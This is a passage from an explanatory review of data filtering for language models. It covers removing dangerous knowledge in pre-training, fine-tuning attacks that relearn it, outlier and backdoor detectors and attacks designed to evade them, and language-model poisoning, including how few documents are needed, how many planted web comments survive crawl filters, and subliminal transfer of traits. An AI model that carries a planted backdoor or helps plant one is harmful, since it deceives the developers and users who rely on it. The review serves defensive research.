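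### Removing dangerous knowledge on purpose

*Deep Ignorance* tested that idea. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to train a model that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons but was otherwise normal. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and modify. A developer can't put a filter around a model that runs on somebody else's computer.

They measured the unwanted knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology. The questions are harmless in themselves, but experts chose them because people who can answer them are closer to knowing something dangerous.

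The filter worked in two stages:

1. A program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms that an LLM had extracted from papers on the unwanted subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training set. This cleared about 91% of documents at almost no cost.
2. A trained classifier read the rest and estimated the probability that each was about an unwanted subject. Documents above a cutoff were discarded and the others went back into the training set.

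The classifier controls the false positive rate. The blocklist includes terms that are common in ordinary medicine, such as "immune complexes" and "subclinical case", and on its own would discard every document with two of them. The researchers trained the classifier on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, including many on general biology. Most of these documents were scientific articles, so the researchers also had an LLM rewrite some as lectures, exams and popular articles to teach the classifier to recognise the subject in other kinds of text.

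How much text the classifier discards depends heavily on its cutoff. In annealing, the last stage of pre-training, developers use more of their best and most specialised text. The blocklist flagged 9.4% of the annealing documents. The classifier discarded 5.0% of all annealing documents at a cutoff of 0.0105, which meant that a probability of about 1% was enough to discard a document. At a cutoff of 0.5, it would have discarded 2.0%. O'Brien and colleagues chose the lower cutoff for their tests because they preferred losing good documents to keeping bad ones.

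They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using different combinations of the two stages. The table gives two scores for the unwanted knowledge, one with the four possible answers in the prompt and one with the model scoring each answer separately. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Filter in main pre-training | Filter in annealing | Unwanted knowledge, answers shown | Unwanted knowledge, answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
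| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Every filtered model did about as well as guessing when the answers were scored separately, but stayed around ten points above chance when the answers were shown, perhaps because the wording of the answers gives clues. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the original WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues had already removed questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, but some clues may have remained.

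Three of the four filtered models beat the unfiltered one on average in the general tests, but most of that gain comes from a single test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the filtered models lost between 0.1 and 1.8 points. The two that used the classifier during annealing lost the least, as one would expect if the classifier was saving useful science text. These tests rule out a large general loss, but they would not show whether a model had become worse at, say, explaining a vaccine to a worried parent.

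The computing bill was small. Building and running both stages for all of pre-training took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

### Why removing words costs less than removing documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) looked for a more selective filter. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology.

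One labelled document, about growing vegetables in water, mostly discusses saving water and energy, but one sentence mentions pathogens and food poisoning. A document filter that keeps many such documents lets the model learn some medicine from the scattered sentences, while one that discards them also removes a lot of text about farming. Radford had seen this kind of learning in 2019, when GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from phrases quoted on English pages. A token filter can remove the few medical words and keep the rest of the document.

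This requires labels for individual words, which would be very slow to produce by hand. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down the activity inside a language model into thousands of separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject. They counted a token as medical if at least two medical features were unusually active on it, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity. The extension is needed for phrases such as "insert the catheter", where "insert" is not itself a medical word. They then used these labels to train a much smaller classifier, which took little enough compute to run on the full training set.

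Training used the filter's labels in two ways. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but does not train the model to predict them. Removal also masks the loss, and it replaces each medical token with a placeholder so the model never receives it.

Rathi and Radford compared token and document filters by training models with 521 million parameters at many cutoffs, which removed from 3% to 50% of the training tokens. They measured how badly each model predicted medical and biological papers (its loss). Among models that were equally bad at predicting medical text, those trained with a token filter predicted biology text better than those trained with a document filter.

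They report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the filtered model's loss on medical text, then estimated that an unfiltered model could reach the same loss with about one 7,000th of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th.

A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a much smaller difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If each tenfold increase in computation cut the loss by 10%, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean that the filtered model's loss was about 50% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean that it was about 17% higher. The 7,000-fold estimate also seems to extrapolate beyond the data, since the smallest unfiltered model in the study, with 61 million parameters, would have used about 1/900 of the largest model's computation. Still,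 the filtered model was certainly much worse at medicine. It scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while its biology score fell only a little.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. They fine-tuned their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

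Rathi and Radford argue that this result is compatible with the toxicity result, although the two look like opposites. A model trained without medical words can identify a medical question by its unfamiliar words, whereas a model trained without abuse has still seen the words that abusers use and must rely on context to classify them. As evidence, they found that the filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as an unfiltered model, but struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease, where nearly everything was unfamiliar.

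### How quickly a filtered model can relearn

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this by training their filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers about the unwanted subjects, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still scored lower on the WMDP-Bio questions than models with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a subject. Circuit breaking also wore off after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the unwanted subjects.

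Glarou and Jaggi (2026) got results in *DETER* that appear to contradict this. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters and, like Rathi and Radford, used medicine as the unwanted subject. They then fine-tuned each model on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it could predict unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
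| --- | --- |
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| DETER | 2.09 million |

Unlearning here means fine-tuning a finished model to remove its knowledge of a subject. DETER, the paper's own method, acts during pre-training. It filters out medical documents and then, every 50 steps, uses some of them for a single step that adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Relearning then took 20 times as much training as it did after document filtering alone, and the model lost slightly more of its knowledge of biology.

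For the document-filtered model, 100,000 tokens was enough, which is about the length of a novel and roughly one 200,000th of the pre-training text. O'Brien and colleagues' models had resisted 3,000 times as much.

Much of the gap probably comes from what the two teams measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, and a model can improve at that by learning the vocabulary and standard phrases of research papers without learning many facts. O'Brien and colleagues measured whether it could pick the right answers to factual questions. The filtered models in the *DETER* experiments also had less to catch up on, since an unfiltered model with 1 billion parameters knows rather little medicine itself. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the learning rate that let each model recover fastest, while O'Brien and colleagues report their attacks at one learning rate.

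The two studies also differ in model size, subject and filter, so neither refutes the other. But Glarou and Jaggi's results show that the 7,000-fold slowdown doesn't indicate how much training a model needs to relearn what was filtered out. The slowdown describes how far behind a filtered model is before anyone tampers with it, and in their experiments a token-filtered model closed its gap in prediction after 230,000 tokens.

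O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand more. They think finding good text on the dangerous subject would be the greater obstacle, and they mention that WMDP's questions and papers, which also cover other subjects, cost over $200,000 to assemble. Medical text is free on PubMed, so we can learn little from the *DETER* experiments about how an attacker would manage when text on a subject is scarce or secret.

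An attacker who has the right text may not need to fine-tune the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and included the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well because they could still use information in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but none of the combinations of defences tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

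## Can removing outliers stop a poisoned training set?

The C4 blocklist and the filter in *Deep Ignorance* remove text on subjects that a developer can describe in advance. Developers usually cannot describe poisoned examples in advance, because the attacker decides what they look like. Most filters against poisoning therefore search for outliers, on the assumption that an example has to be unusual to do harm.

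The case for removing outliers is that examples resembling the clean data would teach a model only what it learns anyway, so an attacker who wants to change the model has to add examples that look different. Suppose a spam filter counts the suspicious words in each email. Legitimate emails average 2 and spam averages 10, so the filter sets its boundary at 6, halfway between them. If an attacker adds three emails with 1,000 suspicious words each to the 97 emails labelled legitimate, the average for that group rises to about 32, far above the average for spam, and the filter no longer works.

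But if the developer first discards every email with more than 20 suspicious words, the attacker's three emails can have at most 20 each. They raise the average only from 2 to 2.54 and move the boundary only from 6 to 6.27.

### How the detectors score an example

An early filter by Nelson and colleagues, called reject on negative impact, measures each example's harm directly. The developer trains a model on a small trusted set, trains it again with one extra example, and rejects the example if the model gets worse. This takes one round of training per example, and it can miss poisoned examples that do harm only in large numbers. If 300 poisoned emails together raised the error rate by 20 percentage points and each contributed equally, one email would raise it by less than 0.07 points, which is less than one extra mistake on a test set of 1,000 emails.

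The other common detectors measure how unusual an example is. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five of them in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Each detector scores every example and discards the highest-scoring ones in each class.

| Detector | Which examples get a high score |
| --- | --- |
| Distance to class centre | Those far from the average of their class |
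| Slab | Those far from that average along the line joining the two class averages |
| Nearest neighbours | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |
| Training loss | Those that a model trained on the whole set fits badly |
| Singular value decomposition (SVD) | Those that do not fit the main patterns of variation in the data |

These detectors represent an email as a list of word counts, which is a point in a space with one dimension per word. The distance to the class centre treats every word alike, so a harmless email with an unusual vocabulary can be far from the centre. The slab detector considers only differences along the direction that separates spam from legitimate mail.

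SVD finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data. Emails about meetings tend to contain both "agenda" and "minutes", for example, so one direction can represent both words. The detector rebuilds each email from these main directions and measures what is left over. An email with an unusual combination of words leaves a large remainder.

### Detectors that use a network's internal features

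A small patch in the corner of a photograph changes few of its pixels, so a photograph with a backdoor trigger can be close to clean ones by all of these measures. The difference may be much larger inside a network that has learned the backdoor. The last layers of an image network reduce each photograph to a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, called its features, and the network uses these to assign a class. If the patch decides the class, it should strongly affect the features.

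Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. The developer trains a network on the suspect data and collects the features of every image with a given label, such as "dog". The developer then compresses the features to a few dimensions and splits the images into two groups, assigning each image to the group with the nearer centre. If all the images are real dogs, the two groups should be similar in size. If an attacker has added cats with a patch and labelled them "dog", the cats tend to form a separate, smaller group. The developer can check by training a new network without that group. If the new network classifies the group as cats, the "dog" labels were probably false.

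Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, instead gave each image a score:

score of image i = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

Here rᵢ is the image's list of features, r̄ is the average of those lists over all images with the same label, and v is the direction in which the features vary most (the top singular vector of the centred features). The score is the squared distance of the image's features from the average along v. The developer discards the images with the highest scores, about 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned images they expect, and retrains the model.

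Suppose 5% of the images labelled "dog" carry the patch, and the patch shifts their features by 10 units in one direction, while clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction. The shift adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75 to the variance in its direction, for a total of 5.75, so v points in the direction of the shift. The average moves by only half a unit, so a typical poisoned image scores about 9.5², or 90, while most clean images score below 6.

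If the shift is only 3 units, it adds 0.43 to the variance. Any natural difference among dogs with a variance of 2, such as the one between puppies and adults, would then determine v instead. The filter would discard unusual dogs and keep most of the poison. A smaller share of poison has the same effect, since at 0.5% even a shift of 10 units adds only 0.5.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks from 2020 and 2023 that make the features of poisoned examples resemble those of clean ones while keeping the backdoor. Researchers have also proved that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor can be indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data.

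### A limit on the damage under a given filter

Testing a filter against known attacks can't show how well it would work against an unknown one. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) tried to calculate the most damage any attacker could do. They assumed that the attacker knows the clean training data and the defence, and can add examples but not change existing ones. They studied indiscriminate poisoning, in which the attacker wants to raise the average error.

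Let n be the number of clean examples and ε the attacker's budget, so that ε = 0.03 means three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. The loss measures how badly a model fits an example and is never negative. For any model θ, define

U(θ) = average loss of θ on the clean data + ε × highest loss of θ on any example that the filter allows

For every choice of θ, U(θ) is an upper limit on the average loss that the poisoned model has on clean data:

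1. The poisoned model's loss on the clean examples is no more than its loss on the clean and poisoned examples together, because the poisoned ones cannot contribute a negative loss.
2. Training selects the model with the lowest combined loss, so this total is no more than the combined loss of θ.
3. The attacker adds εn examples that pass the filter, and none can cost θ more than the worst example the filter allows. Divided by n, the combined loss of θ is therefore no more than U(θ).

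Suppose some θ has an average loss of 0.10 on the clean data and a loss of at most 2 on any example the filter allows. With 3% poison, the limit is 0.10 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.16. Steinhardt and colleagues used a loss function that gives every misclassified example a loss of at least 1, so the error rate cannot exceed 16%. If a looser filter allowed an example with a loss of 20, the limit would be 0.70, which would guarantee only that the error rate is at most 70%.

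Their algorithm searches for the θ with the lowest limit, U. At each step it finds the allowed example that the current θ fits worst, then adjusts θ to reduce U. The examples it finds form a real attack, which can be run to measure how much damage an attacker can do. Steinhardt and colleagues report that this damage often comes close to the limit.

The guarantee is approximate and assumes that the training set is large enough for loss on the training data to match loss on new data, and that the filter does not remove clean examples that matter. It also covers only average loss, which may barely change if an attacker wants one particular email to get through or plants a backdoor.

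Steinhardt and colleagues first tested a filter that uses the true centre of each class, unaffected by poison, which is an unrealistic advantage for the developer. On two image datasets, handwritten 1s and 7s (MNIST-1-7) and photographs of dogs and fish (Dogfish), no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison. The calculated upper limits on the error were 7% and 10%. But on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%.

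They attribute the difference to the many irrelevant features in the reviews, which give the attacker more room to place poison. The reviews have almost 90,000 features, while the handwritten digits have 784. Suppose each clean example has d independent features with a standard deviation of 1. Small deviations add up across the features, so a typical example lies about √d from the centre of its class, and the filter has to allow that distance. An attacker can place poison that far out in a single direction. With 100 features, the allowed distance is 10, and 3% poison moves the class average by 0.3 standard deviations. With 10,000 features, the allowed distance is 100, and the same share of poison moves the average by 3. The slab detector prevents this in only one direction.

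A real developer has to estimate the class centres from data that may include the poison. With up to 5% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still guarantee a low error on both image datasets. But with 30% poison, an attacker could move the estimated centres enough to get examples that did much more harm past the filter. The error on the handwritten digits reached 40%, compared with an upper limit of 7% when the filter used the true centres.

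### Attacks designed to pass the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang then asked whether a smaller amount of poison could beat realistic filters. The attacker could add at most 3% poison. Each of the five detectors discarded 5% of every class, enough to remove nearly all the poison if the detector ranked it as most suspicious. Every detector worked from the combined clean and poisoned data. The attacker did not know which detector the developer would use, so an attack counted as a success only if it raised the error against all five.

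None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tested got past the filters. The usual method moved each poisoned example step by step in the direction that most increased the model's error, without accounting for filters. The team modified it to keep every example within the limits of the class-centre and slab detectors, but the examples ended up scattered and other detectors caught many of them. The error on Enron, a set of real emails labelled as spam or legitimate, stayed at about 10% or less.

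They then designed three new attacks to evade all five detectors. The table gives the highest reported error for each dataset.

| Dataset | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enron emails | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish photographs | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 digits | 0.7% | little change |

For Enron, 3% is about 124 emails, and a third of that number raised the error to 13%. The results for the image datasets agree with the earlier calculation that a simple filter protects them well.

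The new attacks work because a group of poisoned examples can look normal to a detector that would flag any one of them alone. Suppose most emails lie about 10 units from their fifth-nearest neighbour, and a poisoned email lies 40 units from everything else. The nearest-neighbour detector would rank it among the most suspicious in the set. But if the attacker adds six nearly identical poisoned emails, each has five others right beside it, so they rank as the least suspicious. The detector still has to discard 5% of the data, so it discards clean emails instead.

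Grouping also defeats two other detectors, because the developer fits them to data that contains the poison. With enough copies in one place, SVD may include the direction towards them among the main patterns of the data, which leaves only a small remainder of each copy for the detector to flag. The training-loss detector uses a model trained on the poison. Fitting one copy fits them all, which lowers the total training loss a lot, so the model is likely to fit them and the poison then has a low loss. In general, if an attack succeeds in changing the model, the changed model may well fit the poison.

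Koh and colleagues proved that placing all the poison together need not make it less effective. For two-class linear models of the kind they used, an attacker who can produce a model with many different poisoned examples can produce the same model with copies of just two, one in each class. The proof assumes that the region the filter accepts is fixed and convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. A developer could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can avoid this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

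The class-centre and slab detectors are harder to evade because 3% poison barely moves a class average. The attacker has to search for the most harmful examples within the detectors' limits. One of the new attacks took 27 seconds on two processor cores to find poison that raised the Enron error to 17%, while the older style of search took almost five hours. Without the class-centre detector, though, the attacker could have changed the model arbitrarily. The slab and training-loss detectors each reduced the damage by a few points in some of the tests. Removing the nearest-neighbour and SVD detectors would have made no difference to the attacks.

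Koh and colleagues also looked at regularisation, which penalises large weights and so limits how far any one example can change a model. Increasing it sometimes made the attacks more harmful, even though it seems an obvious defence. Other training methods that limit the influence of single examples can be used instead of filtering.

These experiments favoured the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the training procedure and even the test set. Without the test set, the most effective attack was weaker but still raised the Enron error to 19%. The poisoned emails were also lists of word counts that might not correspond to any grammatical text, so a person who read them might well have noticed. A company with a few thousand examples could check them by hand, but this is impractical for a very large dataset.

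All of these models were linear. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) attacked neural networks, using slightly altered photographs with correct labels to make a network misclassify one chosen image. They altered the photographs so that training on them would change the network's weights in much the same direction as training on the chosen image with a wrong label. The poisoned images don't need a shared patch or an unusual appearance, and they are distributed much like clean ones, so a filter that discards outliers does little better than one that discards images at random.

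### Learning the backdoor in order to find it

A backdoor gives a network an easy rule to learn, because the same patch always means the same class. Networks therefore tend to fit backdoor examples sooner than clean ones. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, used this to build HARVEY, a defence that trains a network to recognise the backdoor and then discards the examples the network fits well. A training-loss filter instead discards the examples a model fits badly.

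HARVEY works in four stages:

1. It trains a network on all the data for a short time and treats the half that the network fits best as suspect. If 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned and all fall in that half, their share doubles from 10% to 20%.
2. It trains a new network on the suspect images, then makes that network worse at classifying the others. Any image whose given label now gets a probability above one half counts as suspect, and the half of those that the network fits best become the training set for the next round. After about ten rounds, the network has learned the backdoor and little else.
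3. Many clean images from the attacker's target class are still among the suspects, because the network now favours that class. HARVEY goes back to the network from the first round, which still recognises ordinary images, and uses it to pick out the clean ones and return them to the data.
4. It trains the final network on everything that is no longer suspect.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested the defence against six established backdoor attacks on standard image datasets. They report that, in the worst case, the network put fewer than 2% of images with the trigger in the attacker's class, and that it lost almost no accuracy on clean images. Four other defences each failed against at least one attack.

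In most of these tests, a tenth of the training images were poisoned, which makes the backdoor easy to find. If only 50 of 50,000 images were poisoned, at least 99.8% of the suspect half would still be clean after the first stage, and the second network might learn ordinary easy images instead of the backdoor. The method also needs the poisoned examples to share a simple feature. The poisoned images in *Witches' Brew* have no common trigger, so HARVEY may have much less to learn from them.

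### TraceGuard and the traces of a shared purpose

TraceGuard (Li and colleagues, September 2026) also searches for what the poisoned examples have in common, but without training a network on the suspect data. It filters image-text pairs, such as photographs with captions. Li and colleagues argue that a small amount of poison can affect the model only by pushing it repeatedly in the same direction, and that this repetition should leave traces in the data even if every pair looks plausible.

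Suppose an attacker wants a model to confuse dogs with fire engines, and adds photographs of dogs with captions about fire engines. TraceGuard uses public, pretrained networks to find the ten nearest neighbours of each photograph and each caption, and computes six features. Two measure whether a pair's nearest photographs also have captions similar to its own, and vice versa. The photographs nearest to a poisoned one show dogs and have captions about dogs, so its caption does not match theirs. Two more features compare the neighbourhoods in other ways. The last two measure how often a phrase such as "fire engine" recurs in the dataset, and how much better the caption would match its neighbours' captions without that phrase.

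An honest photograph of a fire station's dog could also score high on some of these. TraceGuard therefore combines the features into five rankings and counts how many of them place each pair in the top 10%. To decide how much to discard, it takes the top fraction p of one ranking and calculates the contrast c, which is the average count inside that fraction minus the average outside it. It then selects the p with the highest value of

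p × (c − 2)

If the top 5% of pairs had a contrast of 3.5, the top 10% a contrast of 3.0 and the top 20% a contrast of 2.3, the values would be 0.075, 0.10 and 0.06, and TraceGuard would choose the top 10%. It then looks for an unusual phrase that many of the selected pairs share. If it finds one, it can select every pair that contains the phrase instead, which adds poisoned pairs that ranked too low to be selected and drops clean pairs that were selected by accident.

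In tests of 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The filter that removed the next largest share of the poison removed 46.9% of it, along with 23.0% of the clean data. TraceGuard's loss of clean data ranged from nothing to 16% across the attacks. In one case, accuracy on clean images fell from 88% to 74%. An ideal filter that removed all the poison and the same total number of pairs did no better.

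Removing most of the poison did not always stop the attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison from the ToxicTextCLIP attack, but the trained model still did what the attacker wanted 94% of the time, slightly more than without a filter. In a separate test, Li and colleagues removed only the poison that TraceGuard had detected, and the attack succeeded 79% of the time. When they removed all the poison, the rate fell to under 2%. The few poisoned examples that TraceGuard missed were enough for the attack to work, as in the arithmetic for an attacker who needs only 250 documents.

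Li and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers who knew exactly how TraceGuard works and varied the images, the wording or both. In two of the attacks, TraceGuard still removed all the poison when only the wording changed. In one of these, BadCLIP++, changing both the images and the wording cut TraceGuard's recall to 1%. But those changes also reduced the attack's success rate without any filter from 87% to 8%. This supports the argument that poison has to leave traces to be effective.

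A third attack, Text-Guided Backdoor, is evidence against relying on that trade-off. When the attacker used just two alternative wordings, TraceGuard's recall fell from 100% to 13% and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from under 2% to 16%. The original attack had succeeded about 31% of the time without a filter, so the adaptive attacker recovered about half of that effect. These attackers tried only a few kinds of change, so a more determined one might do better.

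On datasets without any poison, TraceGuard still discarded 5–10% of the pairs when they came from one source and 20% when they came from several. Clean data also contains repeated phrases and odd pairings, and the method cannot reliably tell when a dataset has no poison. When a dataset mixes sources, some could lose more pairs than others.

Outlier removal also works badly when poison is scarce. TraceGuard adapted well to a dataset that was 20% poison, but it missed the poison at all four rates tested between zero and 5%. Koh and colleagues damaged models with 3% poison, and 250 hostile documents among 100 million would be 0.00025%.

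## Do filters catch poison in language-model training data?

Outlier filters have trouble detecting poison even when it makes up a few per cent of a dataset. Poison in the web text used to train a language model can work at concentrations thousands of times lower.

### How few documents an attacker needs

The main evidence comes from 72 language models trained from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, except for some of the smaller models, which got half or twice as much. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random.

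The researchers used a harmless backdoor that was easy to measure. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, so a model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

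Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Doubling the clean data would halve the share of poison without making the attack much harder. A filter with a fixed false positive rate would also discard twice as many good documents, though there would still be only 250 bad ones to remove.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and fitted a formula to the results:

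success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, an attack needs about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 to reach an 80% success rate, and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The team warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so the exact numbers matter less than how slowly the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the size of the training set.

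Producing gibberish is simple to learn. Nobody has shown that 250 documents could teach a model something complex, such as taking a harmful action in one particular situation while working as an agent, and complex behaviours may need more poison.

They also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught models to switch from English to German after a trigger, then fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. This almost eliminated the backdoor in one model and cut its success rate to below 30% in another. But these examples corrected the exact behaviour they had planted, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted may have none like them.

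### How many planted comments survive the filters

The team put their poison directly into the training data without filtering it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much poison would get through a real pipeline. The attacker in that paper owns no websites and posts comments on other people's pages.

In an analysis they call HalfLife, Graf and colleagues used saved pages from Common Crawl to avoid harming real sites by posting on them. They replaced existing comments on the pages with poisoned questions and answers of about 38 words, then ran the pages through the filters for Dolma 3, an open collection of training text.

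| Stage | Share that passes |
| --- | --- |
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment is still there after a program extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on matters such as length and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

The last three shares multiply to about 5.5%. The chance that an attempt on a random page puts poison into the training set is therefore

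0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comments, though, and an attacker could skip them. Counting only pages with comments, the attacker would need 250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300 comments.

Both figures probably overstate how easy the attack is. In a separate count, only 23% of the pages with comments let visitors post without an account. Moderators and spam blockers would also delete some comments before a crawler saved the page, but HalfLife does not measure how many.

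The filters removed 94.5% of the pages that still contained poison after text extraction, but they also removed 92.8% of the pages when Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place. The pipeline therefore discards most pages with comments, whether or not they contain poison, and its false positive rate as a poison detector is almost as high as its recall.

Graf and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who used an LLM to revise the comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters. The share that survived did not rise significantly, probably because the filters score whole pages and 38 words barely change the score of a long article. An attacker might do better by choosing pages that are likely to pass. A developer could prevent this attack by removing all comments before training, but would also lose every useful reply on a patients' forum.

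Advertisements would be a poor way to plant poison, even without filtering. Advertising networks load their content when a browser opens the page, and Common Crawl saves the page without running the code that loads the advertisements. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the saved pages.

### Rewriting removes strange text better than false claims

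Some developers use an LLM to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tried this on poisoned pages that had passed every filter, using GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Share of documents where it survived |
| --- | --- |
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A trigger attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
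| The harmful answer itself | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company or its products are better than a rival's | 65.3% |

An attacker would need about 21,000 gibberish documents for 250 to survive rewriting, and more to make up for losses to other filters. But a faithful paraphrase keeps a false claim, because the claim is part of the document's meaning.

Graf and colleagues tested the effect of such claims by training models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included short comparisons favouring one company, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often each model gave a new statement favouring that company a higher probability than the same statement with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models did so 52–55% of the time before instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers. The next table shows how many percentage points the poison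 added when it made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

| Parameters | Added by poison before instruction tuning | Added by poison after instruction tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Instruction tuning removed more of the effect from the larger models. But even the largest is small by current standards, and the pattern may not hold for bigger models. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, although they planted those backdoors after pre-training.

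The experiment also doesn't show that 250 comments could change a model's preferences. The smallest amount of poison Graf and colleagues tested was 0.001% of the tokens, which added 11.2 points in the largest model before instruction tuning and 2.3 after. For that model, 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 gibberish documents contained. But comments are much shorter than those documents, so an attacker would need roughly 10,000 of them in the training set. At a 0.13% chance per page, that means trying nearly 8 million random pages, or posting about 250,000 comments if the attacker skips pages without comments.

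### Subliminal learning

A careful reader could find a false claim or a run of gibberish in training data. Subliminal learning is harder to spot because the model picks up a trait from data that has no apparent connection to that trait.

Cloud and colleagues introduced the term "subliminal learning" in 2025. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Broadly harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student through numbers.

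Cloud and colleagues also proved that a small enough training step on a teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about. A simplified version of the argument starts with a teacher and a student whose weights differ by a small amount δ. For any input, their outputs then differ by about Jδ, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one step changes the student's weights by a small positive multiple of JᵀJδ. To see whether this is a step towards the teacher, take its inner product with δ:

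δᵀJᵀJδ = ‖Jδ‖²

This is a squared length, so it cannot be negative, and the step never points away from the teacher. The calculation does not depend on the subject of the input.

The theorem assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights and that the trait is in the teacher's weights. In the owl experiment, the teacher's preference came from a prompt, so the theorem does not fully cover that experiment.

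Gisler and colleagues tested whether the effect also occurs in ordinary prose when the teacher has almost no choice in what to say. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a prompt saying it loved a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects such as microscopes. A second LLM scored how well each paraphrase kept the meaning, and the researchers discarded those that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 and any that contained words related to the animal. They then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

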